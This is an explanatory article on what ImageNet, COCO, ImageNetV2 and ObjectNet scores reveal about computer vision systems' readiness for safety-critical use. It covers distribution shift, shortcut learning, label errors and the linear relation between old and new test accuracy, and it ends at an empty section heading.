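# ImageNet, COCO and other benchmarks versus real-world deployment: what scores say about readiness for safety-critical use

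## What a benchmark score measures and what deployment asks

Computer vision systems extract information from images, such as what a photograph shows, where each object is, or whether an eye scan shows disease. Researchers compare these systems on benchmarks. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, define a benchmark as a dataset and metric that a research community adopts as its common way of comparing methods.

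Shared tests let people compare systems. Before FERET, a US programme for testing face recognition that began in 1993, few developers had tried their algorithms on a common set of pictures, and nobody could make an informed comparison. Problems arise when people also take a high score as a sign that a system is ready to drive, diagnose or work near people. Whether a score supports that conclusion depends first on what the test included.

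### ImageNet and COCO

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs arranged by the nouns in WordNet, a database of English words in which synonyms share one entry. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, counted 14,197,122 images under 21,841 entries. Researchers usually quote scores on a smaller part, which the organisers used for a yearly competition between 2010 and 2017. It has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The classes include "abacus", "restaurant" and some 120 breeds of dog.

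ImageNet's organisers collected pictures by searching for each noun and its synonyms on several image search engines, first in English and then in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to check that each picture matched its noun. Several workers voted on each image, with more votes for difficult classes such as "Burmese cat". When the organisers rechecked 1,500 test images by hand, they found 5 wrong labels, though later estimates put the error rate in the validation set at about 6%.

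Each image in the ImageNet classification task has one label, which the system must predict. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the classifier's first choice is the labelled class. The competition used top-5 error, the share for which the label is missing from the classifier's five best guesses, because many photographs contain several objects but only one is labelled. Russakovsky and colleagues describe the purpose as estimating the content of photographs for retrieval and automatic annotation, or finding and tagging pictures.

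COCO, short for Common Objects in Context, instead requires a detector to mark the location of every object of certain categories in a picture and name it. Lin, Maire and colleagues (*Microsoft COCO*, 2014) built the dataset because an ordinary image search for "bike" returns bicycles in profile, unobstructed and near the centre of the frame. They searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for pairs such as "dog + car", which returned more cluttered scenes. To choose the categories, they combined word lists with the names children aged 4 to 8 gave to everything they could see around them, then voted on the candidates.

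Labelling COCO took over 70,000 hours of paid work. Eight workers marked which categories appeared in an image, eight put a cross on each object, one traced its outline, and three to five more judged the tracing. The full dataset had 328,000 images and 2.5 million labelled objects in 91 categories, 80 of which were in the first release. *Semantic Segmentation based Scene Understanding in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes the version people now download as having 330,000 images, more than 200,000 of them labelled, and 1.5 million objects in 80 categories.

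Lin and colleagues also ran an early test of whether a detector scores as well on a different dataset. They trained one on PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark with 20 categories, and tested it on those categories in both PASCAL VOC and COCO. Its average precision was 29.6 on PASCAL VOC and 16.9 on COCO. Both datasets consist of photographs from the internet, so a different way of searching for pictures was enough to lower the score by 43 percent.

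### What a test score estimates

Developers usually split their data at random, fit the system to the training set, and score it on a test set not used in training. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain that this assumes both sets come from the same distribution, meaning that the same process generated and sampled the data. This assumption is usually abbreviated i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed".

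Test accuracy estimates the probability that a classifier f gives the correct label y to a new image x from P, the source of the test images. The estimate is very good, with a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points for a classifier that gets 76% of 50,000 images right. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the score as a contract about average performance on future data from P. The contract does not cover any other source, or any particular group of images within P.

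A single accuracy figure also hides the difference between missing something and raising a false alarm. Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of real cases that a system finds. Precision is the share of its alarms that are right. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone. Take 1,000 patients of whom 50 have a disease, and a system that flags 45 of those 50 along with 95 of the 950 healthy people. Its recall is 90% and its specificity is 90%, but its precision is 45 out of 140, or 32%. (Specificity has no natural meaning for an object detector, since nobody can count the places in a photograph where there is no object. Detectors get average precision, which combines recall and precision in one number.)

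Distribution shift is the general name for a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it meets later. It comes in several kinds:

- The inputs change while the right answers stay the same. A doorbell camera that learned its owner's family in summer meets hats, scarves and snow in January.
- The classes turn up in different proportions. Suppose the disease test above moves from a specialist clinic to general screening, where 5 people in 1,000 are ill instead of 50. Recall and specificity can both stay at 90%, and precision still falls from 32% to about 4%.
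- The meaning of a label changes. An American photo app files a picture of an oval leather ball under "football". For a user in Manchester that is wrong, although not a pixel differs.
- Objects arrive that belong to no class the system knows. A supermarket scale that recognises thirty kinds of fruit will give the thirty-first one of its thirty names, unless its makers gave it a way to decline.

Every ImageNet test image belongs to one of the 1,000 classes, so the test includes no images from outside them. Shifts between old and new data can also be hard for people to see. Geirhos and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell the two sets of data apart, which it can do only if they differ.

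### Shortcuts and underspecification

A shift in the data does harm only where a system depends on something that changes. Geirhos and colleagues call a decision rule a shortcut if it does well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data from elsewhere. In their toy example, a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters broke the link between shape and position, because it had learned to classify by position instead of shape.

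At least three rules fit the training pictures: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on pictures from the same source cannot reveal which rule a network has learned. Real photographs can cause the same problem. Cows usually stand on grass, so a classifier can do well on cows by detecting grass, and then fail on a cow on a beach. Adding more data does not reliably fix this, since most of the new pictures will also show cows on grass.

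Geirhos and colleagues want tests on shifted data to become standard, and one of their conditions for a good test is that most current models struggle with it. That condition makes sense for research, but it means that the published performance gaps come disproportionately from tests chosen for being hard. A system's performance could drop less in ordinary use.

Shortcuts might suggest that a given dataset leads every system into the same mistake. D'Amour and colleagues found something less orderly. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different models that score equally well on the ordinary test. To show it, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet with identical settings apart from the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. They also made 30 versions of BiT, a much larger network that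 had first learned from about 300 million other images. They scored all of them on ImageNet and on copies of its validation images that other researchers had artificially degraded. These are the top-1 accuracies at the strongest level of damage, as percentages, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets:

| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
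| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |

The ResNet-50 copies score nearly the same on ordinary images, but their scores vary more than twenty times as widely on pixelated ones. A buyer who chose a copy by its score on ordinary images would be leaving its performance on pixelated images to chance.

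The same team repeated the exercise with ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. The versions differed more from one another on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Only 287 images came from that camera, but the difference in spread was statistically significant (one-sided p = 0.007).

On pixelated images, the average ResNet-50 lost 56 points, while the random seed moved a typical copy's score by only two or three. Underspecification therefore explains why copies that differ only in their seed diverge, but it accounts for little of the average drop. Evidence from one trained copy still does not automatically apply to the next, even when the developer made no deliberate changes. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing the required behaviour directly, by scoring subgroups separately, scoring on deliberately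 shifted data, or altering a single input and checking whether the answer changes when it should not.

### The "human-level" result of 2015

*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), released by Microsoft Research in February 2015, did much to shape how people read ImageNet scores. Its combination of six networks reached a top-5 error of 4.94% on the competition's test set. The researchers compared this with a human error of 5.1% and wrote that, to their knowledge, their system was the first to surpass human-level performance on the task.

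The 5.1% error rate came from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test image beside the list of 1,000 classes, with 13 sample pictures for each class. The annotator practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500, choosing up to five classes for each and taking about a minute per image. A second annotator, who practised on 100 images and labelled 258, got 12.0% wrong. "Human level" could therefore have meant 12%, depending on the annotator and how long they practised. With a sample of 1,500, the standard error of the 5.1% figure is about 0.6 points, so a difference of 0.16 points is far too small to establish a lead.

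The kinds of error are more informative than the totals. Russakovsky and colleagues compared the first annotator with GoogLeNet, the winning system of 2014. Of the annotator's errors, 37% were confusions between closely similar classes, such as breeds of dog, and 24% came from not realising that the right class was on the list. GoogLeNet was good at distinguishing breeds, but about 21% of its errors involved objects that were small or thin in the picture, a kind of mistake the annotator never made. Another 13% involved photographs with colour filters. In a car, GoogLeNet's weakness with small or thin objects is much more worrying than the annotator's difficulty with breeds, because a distant pedestrian looks small and thin, whereas a driver doesn't need to know a dog's breed to brake for it.

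Kaiming He and colleagues wrote that their result "does not indicate that machine vision outperforms human vision on object recognition in general". They added that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects in cases that people find trivial.

### Can a dataset stand for general ability?

Raji and colleagues argue that no dataset could have supported such a reading. Their title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. He finds an odd assortment of rooms, including one for carrots, and a last door marked "Everything Else" that opens onto the street. In 2009, ImageNet's creators described their collection as "the most comprehensive and diverse coverage of the image world".

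The objection concerns what psychologists call construct validity, whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Raji and colleagues argue that a test of general visual recognition would need classes chosen from a theory of what recognition involves. ImageNet's classes came from WordNet, which linguists had made for other purposes. Its images also come from a particular period and mostly from certain countries. In the 2011 version, 45% of the images whose location could be identified came from the United States, and only about 1% each from China and India. On this view, adding more images would not make ImageNet a measure of general visual recognition. Researchers still cite the argument, for instance in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026).

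Russakovsky and colleagues answered the common complaint that ImageNet's objects are too large and too central. They measured object size and clutter and found ImageNet's images comparable to those of PASCAL VOC, and in many respects harder. Because this compares one benchmark with another, it doesn't address the larger objection that benchmark images may not represent what a system encounters in deployment.

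Still, Raji and colleagues' position paper does not measure how much performance any system loses in use. They do not deny that benchmarks are useful, but they want them tied to concrete, well-described tasks. Some of what a network learns from ImageNet does transfer to other tasks. The developers of the retinal model that D'Amour and colleagues tested started from a network trained on ImageNet's images of dogs and household goods. Raji and colleagues' argument establishes that a high score does not prove general visual ability, but it takes experiments to find out how misleading the score is for a particular job.

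### From accuracy to readiness

A system is ready for safety-critical use when there is adequate evidence that the rate and severity of the harm it causes in a stated setting are acceptable. Accuracy partly measures the rate of harm but not its severity. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who says 80% accuracy may be enough for classifying irises, but 99% or more might be necessary for telling whether a mushroom someone plans to eat is poisonous. A leaderboard counts all errors equally, so mistaking one spaniel for another lowers the score as much as mistaking a death cap for a field mushroom.

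The number of pedestrians a system encounters also matters. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector has 99% recall for pedestrians. A car that passes 100 pedestrians a day would miss about one of them, and a fleet of 500 such cars would miss about 500 a day.

Those misses will not be spread evenly. If 900 of the 1,000 encounters happen in daylight and 100 in the dark, and 8 of the 10 misses are in the dark, recall is 99.8% by day and 92% by night. A car driven only at night would then miss 80 people in 1,000. This split is invented, but such unevenness is normal. The system of He and colleagues had an average error of 4.94%, but it made no errors in 113 of the 1,000 classes and failed on 49% of the letter openers.

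Errors also cluster in time. If a detector with a 1% miss rate made its errors independently, the chance of it missing the same pedestrian in ten pictures in a row would be 0.01^10, which is effectively never. But if the cause persists from picture to picture, such as a dark coat against a dark hedge, the chance of ten misses in a row can be close to 1%, even though the detector's recall is the same.

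The consequences of a missed detection depend on the rest of the system. A mediocre detector can be acceptable if radar detects what the camera misses, the driver is paying attention, or the car is moving slowly enough to stop. But these safeguards can fail at the same time as the detector, for instance when a driver has learned to trust it.

### The claim and its main rival

The case against reading scores as readiness has five premises.

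1. A benchmark score estimates average performance on data from the same source as the test set.
2. Deployment brings data from other sources, with different inputs, class frequencies, label meanings or kinds of object.
3. On such data performance usually falls, by an amount that the score does not reveal.
4. Harm depends also on severity, exposure, the clustering of errors and the surrounding system, and the score records none of these.
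5. People nevertheless treat high scores as evidence of readiness.

The conclusion is that benchmark scores overstate readiness. The first premise follows from how the tests work. The second and third are empirical, and most of the dispute is about them. The fourth is true but doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low. A score that omits severity and the surrounding system could understate readiness as easily as overstate it, so the conclusion rests mainly on the third premise. The drop in performance has to be real, common, and large enough that the rest of the system does not compensate for it. For the fifth premise, Raji and colleagues give examples from marketing, including their claim that the Chinese company Baidu cheated on ImageNet to exaggerate what its products could do.

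A rival view is that rankings carry over to the field even though absolute scores do not, so a model that beats another on the benchmark will also beat it in deployment, even when both do worse there. A benchmark would then be a sound guide to which system to choose, and the only error would be to expect a model that scores 90% on the benchmark to score 90% in the field. Figures from D'Amour and colleagues provide evidence for this view. BiT beats ResNet-50 by 10 points on ordinary images, and it also wins under every kind of damage in the table. When other researchers collected ImageNet's test set a second time, scores fell but the models kept nearly the same order.

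Among the 50 copies of ResNet-50, however, ordinary accuracy did not detectably predict accuracy on damaged images. This is weak evidence against the rival view that benchmark rankings carry over to use, because differences of a tenth of a point on the ordinary test are about what chance would produce, which left hardly any ranking to carry over. The rival view is probably right about large differences between models and uninformative about tiny ones. A model that led clearly on a benchmark but fell behind in use would be strong evidence against it. Even a reliable ranking would only show a hospital or a carmaker which candidate was best, and the best candidate may still miss too many people.

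## ImageNet's test set, collected a second time

Much of the evidence that benchmark rankings carry over to new data comes from one experiment. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the procedure that had produced ImageNet's test images to collect 10,000 new ones, then scored existing classifiers on them. They kept the same classes, source of photographs and instructions to labellers. The classifiers scored about 11 to 14 points lower on the new images than on the originals. The difference should have been within about a point if the original scores were a reliable guide to pictures of that kind.

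### Repeating the procedure

Most researchers compare models on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, so Recht and colleagues reproduced that set, referred to here as the test set. They took candidate pictures from Flickr, using the documented search queries for each class. They only used pictures uploaded around the time of the original collection, because objects such as cars and mobile phones had changed in appearance since.

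Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then saw grids of 48 pictures with the definition of a class and a link to its Wikipedia article, and selected the pictures that belonged to the class. At least ten workers judged each picture. A picture's selection frequency is the share of workers who select it, so a picture that 7 out of 10 workers accept as a throne has a selection frequency of 0.7. Recht and colleagues mixed original ImageNet pictures into the grids to measure their selection frequencies too. For each class, they drew ten new pictures so that the spread of selection frequencies matched that of the old ones. They then checked the pictures by hand and removed wrong labels. The resulting dataset is ImageNetV2.

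These are some of the top-1 accuracies, as percentages:

| Model | Old images | New images | Fall in points | Rank, old and new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1, 3 |
| NASNet (large) | 82.5 | 72.2 | 10.3 | 4, 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21, 21 |
| Inception v3 | 78.0 | 66.1 | 11.9 | 23, 24 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 | 43, 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64, 64 |
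| Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 | 65, 65 |

The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, which Recht and colleagues equate to about five years of progress in the field. The models' ranking hardly changed. NASNet moved from fourth place to first, but its score was the same as the old leader's to a tenth of a point, and 10,000 images are too few to distinguish models that close.

### The line between old and new scores

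Recht and colleagues found that a straight line described the relationship well. In percentages,

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

A model that scores 80% on the old images is predicted to score 88.8 − 20.2 = 68.6% on the new ones. If it actually scores 72%, it has lost 8 points but is 3.4 points above the prediction.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call this surplus effective robustness. They define it as ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁), where acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one, and β(acc₁) is the shifted accuracy expected of a standard model with the same acc₁. They introduced it because comparing shifted scores alone can mislead. If one model drops from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%, the second scores higher on the new images even though it lost 14 points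 and the first lost 5.

The straight line fits less well at the extremes. It predicts 18.8% for Fisher vectors, a method from before neural networks dominated the field, but they scored 24.1%. The 5.3-point difference would count as effective robustness, though it comes from the shape of the line rather than any special quality of the method. Recht and colleagues got a better fit on a probit scale, which converts each accuracy with the inverse of the normal distribution, stretching differences near 0% and 100%. Taori and colleagues use a similar scale, the logit, to define β. A probit line drawn through only AlexNet and PNASNet comes within about a point of the Fisher vector score. The two lines agree at 80%, so the worked example is unaffected, but for a model at 90% the probit line predicts about 82% and the straight line predicts 79.7%.

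Recht and colleagues also give a simple model of why the scores might fall on a line. In it, every image has a difficulty, every classifier has a skill s, and the chance of a right answer rises with skill minus difficulty. If difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², a classifier's accuracy is Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A harder test set has a larger μ, which lowers every classifier's score but does not change their order. They offer this as an illustration and do not claim it is the true explanation.

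### Three possible causes

To look for the cause of the fall, Recht and colleagues split the difference in error into three terms. Let L_S be a model's error on the old test set S, and L_D its error on D, the whole population of pictures that S came from. L_S′ and L_D′ are the same quantities for the new test set. Then

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′).

The term L_S − L_D is the adaptivity gap. Researchers had tuned their models against the same images for years, which can improve scores on those images without making the models better at recognizing new ones. The distribution gap, L_D − L_D′, is the effect of any systematic difference between the old and new images. L_D′ − L_S′ is sampling error, which comes from chance in which new images were selected.

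Sampling error is far too small to explain the result. With 10,000 images, the 95% confidence interval extends at most about 1 percentage point either way, and the 99.99% interval at most about 2.

The slope of the line is the main evidence against the usual suspicion, that models had overfit to the test set. Later models followed more rounds of tuning on the same images. If that tuning had mostly taught them those particular images, their gains should have shrunk on new ones, and the slope would be below 1. Recht and colleagues found a slope of 1.11, with a 95% interval of 1.07 to 1.19, so each point gained on the old images came with slightly more than a point on the new ones. They found the same pattern, with a slope of 1.69, on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images in ten classes. But they admit that this doesn't rule out every kind of overfitting. Reuse of the test set could have raised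 every model's score by about the same amount, which would leave the slope unchanged. Checking for this would require images from the original collection that had been kept hidden, and they knew of none.

"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" presents direct evidence for the remaining explanation, the distribution gap. The researchers built two more test sets from the same Flickr candidates, requiring more agreement among workers. When the average selection frequency was 0.73, as in ImageNetV2, accuracy fell by 11.8 points on average. At 0.85 it fell by 3.2 points, and at 0.93 it rose by 2.1. They had checked the labels in all three sets by hand. Changing how clear the pictures had to be therefore moved scores by about 14 points, roughly the full range of scores among the convolutional networks that came after AlexNet. The researchers concluded that the models had trouble with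 slightly harder images.

### Noise in the selection of images

This explanation seems to conflict with the average selection frequencies, which were 0.73 for ImageNetV2 and 0.71 for the original images. By that measure, the new pictures should have been no harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argue that the matching failed because ten workers give only a noisy measurement of how recognisable a picture is.

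They explain the problem with two piles of coins. The coins in one pile always land heads, while those in the other are fair. If you flip every coin ten times and keep only the fair coins that landed heads every time, their results match those of the rigged coins, but more flips would show that they are fair. Similarly, most Flickr candidates are less clear than ImageNet's pictures, which had already passed a filter. When a Flickr picture and an ImageNet picture both have a measured frequency of 0.75, the Flickr picture's figure is more likely to have been raised by the chance selection of workers, so its true frequency is probably lower.

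Engstrom and colleagues work this out for a simple case. They assume that n workers judge each picture and that the true frequencies follow a beta distribution, with parameters α and β for Flickr pictures and α + 1 and β for ImageNet pictures. A share n/(n + α + β) of the matched set then resembles ImageNet, and the rest resembles unfiltered Flickr. With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 29% of the supposedly matched set would still look like unfiltered Flickr.

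Engstrom and colleagues then measured the frequencies again, with 40 new workers for each picture. The original images averaged 85.2% and ImageNetV2 averaged 80.7%, so the new set was more than 4 points lower, not 2 points higher as it had first appeared. When they repeated the matching on the original data with five workers per picture instead of ten, the fall in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14, as expected if noise was the cause.

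They reweighted the new images by the remeasured frequencies to estimate how models would have done on a properly matched set. This cut the average gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. The reweighting has a milder form of the same bias, since 40 workers are also a finite sample. A standard statistical correction reduced the gap to 4.6 points, and a model of the true frequencies reduced it to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5.

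The models scored 11 to 14 points lower on ImageNetV2, and their order and the linear trend hold after the correction. But about 4 points is a better estimate of how far scores would fall if the original collection process were repeated faithfully. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that some of that remaining drop also comes from noise they did not model, such as some workers being more willing than others to click on anything.

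The correction also weakens the argument against overfitting. The corrected slope is 1.01, with an uncertainty of 0.09. This is still far from what we would see if models had improved only on the old images, but their gains on the new images could be slightly smaller than on the old ones. The remaining 3.6-point drop in accuracy could also include some overfitting that affects all models equally.

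For safety-critical use, how much accuracy falls on harder pictures matters more than how those pictures got into the test set. The two teams agree that the new pictures are harder, and a modest drop in the share of people who recognise a picture at a glance came with a loss of about 8 points in classifier accuracy. Test-set builders can leave out unclear pictures, but a self-driving car has to handle whatever its camera records. People may lose less accuracy than classifiers on the new pictures, since Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which human accuracy was similar on the two sets. These results don't measure the loss on the road or in a clinic, where the mix of easy and hard images is different again.

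### Wrong and missing labels

Some of the errors in these scores come from wrong labels in the test, not from the model. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators recheck all 50,000 validation images, with suggestions from several models. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong, twice the earlier estimate of 6%. In 8.3% of the images, the label was wrong but another of the 1,000 classes was right. A further 3.8% contained nothing from any of the classes. The annotators traced one photograph, labelled as a Saharan horned viper, to a wildlife biologist in Utah and found that it showed a sidewinder, a similar-looking American species.

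A third of the images also show objects from more than one class. In a photograph labelled "computer mouse", the annotators marked a keyboard, a desk, a mobile phone and several other things. Any of these answers would count as wrong under top-1 accuracy.

These errors limit the score a classifier can reach without repeating them. Of the 48,114 images with at least one valid class, 43,964, or 91.4%, have a correct original label. A classifier that always named something in the picture could therefore match the original label at most 91.4% of the time, and less if it sometimes named a different object from the one labelled. EVA-02, the strongest of the ten models that Volkov and colleagues tested, comes close to that limit, with 91.3% on the original labels. But it scores only 91.4% on the corrected labels, which means it is wrong on more than 8% of the images, so it must be matching some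 of the wrong original labels. It probably learned to do this from training labels with similar mistakes, although Volkov and colleagues relabelled only the validation images and make no claim about the training set.

Models that rely less on ImageNet's own training labels gain more from the corrections. The accuracy of OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.4 rises from 72.5% to 77.6%. On pictures with a single valid class and a wrong original label, it gives the correct answer 46% of the time, compared with 36% for EVA-02.

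Some rankings also change. DINOv3 leads SigLIP 2 by 86.5% to 85.8% on the original labels, but SigLIP 2 leads by 88.4% to 87.7% on the corrected labels. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) also compares models on the original validation set and a cleaner version, and finds no single model that is consistently best on both. A one-point lead near the top of the table is therefore weak grounds for choosing one model over another, even before the data shifts.

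Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, argue that missing labels also explain much of the fall in accuracy on ImageNetV2. They scored 315 models on both test sets. With one permitted answer per image, accuracy fell by about 6 to 14 points. When they accepted any valid label, it fell by 0 to 11 points, and 78 models lost less than a point.

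The comparison has a serious weakness, because the extra labels for the two sets came from different projects. By those labels, 16% of the old images and 48% of the new ones have more than one valid answer. But Anzaku and colleagues also cite an earlier check of 1,000 images from each set, in which the shares were 30.0% and 34.4%, and Volkov and colleagues put the share for the old images at 33%. The extra labels for the old set seem to have left out many valid answers. Marking the new test more generously than the old one would shrink the gap even if the models did no better. Multiple objects probably explain some of the fall, but this experiment does not establish that the fall disappears for 78 models.

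### Where the linear trend holds and where it fails

Taori and colleagues used 204 ImageNet models to test how well ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy on shifted data. For the 78 models trained in the standard way, the r² on ImageNetV2 rounded to 1.00, so ordinary accuracy accounted for almost all the variation in the new scores. The trend was nearly as strong on ObjectNet, a set of photos of household objects in unusual positions.

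Their testbed also included 86 models that used methods meant to make them more robust. On ImageNetV2 and similar collections of new photographs, these methods gave little or no effective robustness. Training on much more data sometimes helped. One model trained on 300 million extra images lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6, but another trained on the same collection had an effective robustness of −0.2 points.

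Robustness to artificial damage, such as blur and added noise, was also only weakly correlated (0.24) with robustness to new photographs. The differences that D'Amour and colleagues found between copies of one network on pixelated images are therefore a poor guide to how much those copies would differ on new, undamaged photographs.

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues extended the test to more than 3,000 models and several kinds of task. The linear fit on the probit scale had an R² of 0.996 for ImageNetV2 and 0.984 for satellite images taken in later years than the training images. Old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same lines as neural networks. Training for longer, or on more data from the same source, moved a model along the line but not above it.

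They also found exceptions:

- On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which the task is to detect breast cancer that has spread, models with about 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50% to 95% on a new one. With two possible answers, 50% is what guessing would give. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread.
- When they added random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures, the R² fell to 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same statistical structure as the pictures themselves.
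- On photographs from wildlife cameras, the trend depended on how they split the data, and models that had first learned from ImageNet followed a different line from the rest.

The noise result fits their mathematical explanation. In a simplified setting with normally distributed data, they prove that accuracies fall close to a line if the shift changes the spread of the data by the same factor in every direction. Accuracies can stray from the line if the spread changes more in some directions than in others, or if a model's extra training data contains information about the shift.

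*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that models with higher accuracy on ordinary test data can have lower accuracy on shifted data when they memorise wrong labels and the data also contains irrelevant features.

The view that rankings carry over even though scores do not is well supported for new photographs of the same classes. Its failure on Camelyon17 matters more for safety than its success on ImageNetV2, because a hospital buying a cancer detector faces the same kind of change as in Camelyon17. The hospital could not have known from the 95% score whether the detector would work well on its own slides or do no better than guessing. Even where the linear trend holds, someone has to collect and label data from the new setting to find out how much accuracy drops.

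### Current scores

The scores that Recht and colleagues reported are now out of date. The best models they tested dated from 2018, and EVA-02's 91.3% on the original images is more than 8 points above the top score among them. By the end of 2024, models had also narrowed the gap between the two test sets. Anzaku and colleagues tested 315 models, including the 100 most accurate in a widely used public library, and the smallest drop on ImageNetV2 was about 6 points, compared with about 10 in 2019.

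More recent ImageNetV2 results cover smaller systems that match pictures to written descriptions instead of learning from ImageNet's labelled examples. *LAGO* (2026) reports scores from 46% to 65% for such systems on the full 10,000 images. The top score, 65.45%, came from a method that uses CLIP, an image-and-text model OpenAI released in 2021, without further training. PNASNet scored higher, at 72.2%, but it had trained on over a million labelled ImageNet pictures, so the difference doesn't show that the field has gone backwards.

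Volkov and colleagues tested EVA-02, GPT-5.4 and the other strong models on ImageNet's validation images, not on ImageNetV2. If the 2019 relationship still held, a model that scored 91% on the validation images would score about 81% on ImageNetV2 by the straight line, or 83% by the probit line through AlexNet and PNASNet. Both estimates extend the trend beyond the models that produced it, and extra training data could raise a current model's score above both.

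ImageNetV2 has wrong labels too. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of its 10,000 images are mislabeled, based on how often GPT-5.4 and a version of SigLIP 2 agree with each other but not with the label. The estimate assumes that the two models make the same mistake no more often on ImageNetV2 than on the original images, which is doubtful if the new pictures are harder. If the estimate is roughly right, wrong labels could account for around 4 points of a current model's apparent errors on ImageNetV2, as much as the whole gap Engstrom and colleagues left unexplained.

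## Household objects, camera traps and photographs from around the world

Recht and colleagues tried to make their new pictures as much like ImageNet's as possible. People who use a classifier usually have pictures from other sources, such as a phone held over a kitchen table, an automatic camera in a forest, or a microscope. When researchers tested ImageNet models on many such pictures, accuracy fell by anywhere from about 4 points to more than 40, depending heavily on the model's training data.

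### Objects photographed at home

People tend to post photographs that show objects from their usual side in their usual place. Most chairs in ImageNet, for example, stand upright and face the camera. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) designed *ObjectNet* to avoid these regularities, which a classifier can use as shortcuts. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to photograph objects in their own homes, following instructions chosen at random.

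Each worker picked something they owned from a list of ten objects. A phone app then assigned a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), one of 50 rotations for the object, and a camera angle (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees). A box drawn over the camera's view showed the orientation, which workers could match to within about 20 degrees. They saw no example photographs, because an example might have led them to pick a typical-looking teapot over an odd one.

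The 5,982 workers sent in 95,824 pictures, and Barbu and colleagues kept 50,000, as many as in ImageNet's validation set. Nearly a quarter of the submissions were photographs of a screen, taken by workers who did not have the object. The final set covers 313 classes, 113 of which also appear in ImageNet. It has no training portion, and its licence forbids training models on it. In some ways the pictures are easier than ImageNet's, since the object is usually in the middle with little in front of it.

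Barbu and colleagues tested six classifiers from 2012 to 2018 on the classes ObjectNet shares with ImageNet and reported that accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet. ResNet-152 got 29% of the ObjectNet pictures right, compared with about 78% on ImageNet as a whole, a relative loss of roughly 60%. In a preliminary test, seven people named the objects in the scenes correctly about 95% of the time.

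Barbu and colleagues compared ResNet-152's accuracy across settings to test whether the random instructions explained the fall. The gap between the best and worst settings was 15 points for the room, 20 for the object's rotation and 15 for the camera's viewpoint. These are differences within ObjectNet, so they do not show how much of the fall from ImageNet each factor caused. Barbu and colleagues also report that accuracy mostly returns to ImageNet's level when only the best-scoring settings are kept.

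Both results probably overstate the effect of the settings, because the researchers ranked the settings separately for each class before averaging. Suppose a class has 160 pictures, spread evenly over four rooms, and the classifier gets 29% of them right whatever the room. By chance alone, accuracy in the best and worst rooms would differ by nearly 15 points on average. With three viewpoints, the gap would be about 10 points. The chance gap is smaller for very easy or very hard classes, but much of the reported effect of the room could still be noise. Classifiers clearly did far worse on these photographs, but it is uncertain how much each control contributed, since home snapshots also differ from ImageNet's pictures in lighting and clutter.

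Barbu and colleagues made one exception to their own licence and retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of the pictures. Accuracy on the shared classes rose from 29% to 39% with 8 pictures per class, and to 50% with 64. An earlier survey had found that 8 pictures per class added about 37 points on eleven other datasets. Here, a handful of pictures from the new setting would not have been enough to fix a classifier.

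### Whole scenes and cropped objects

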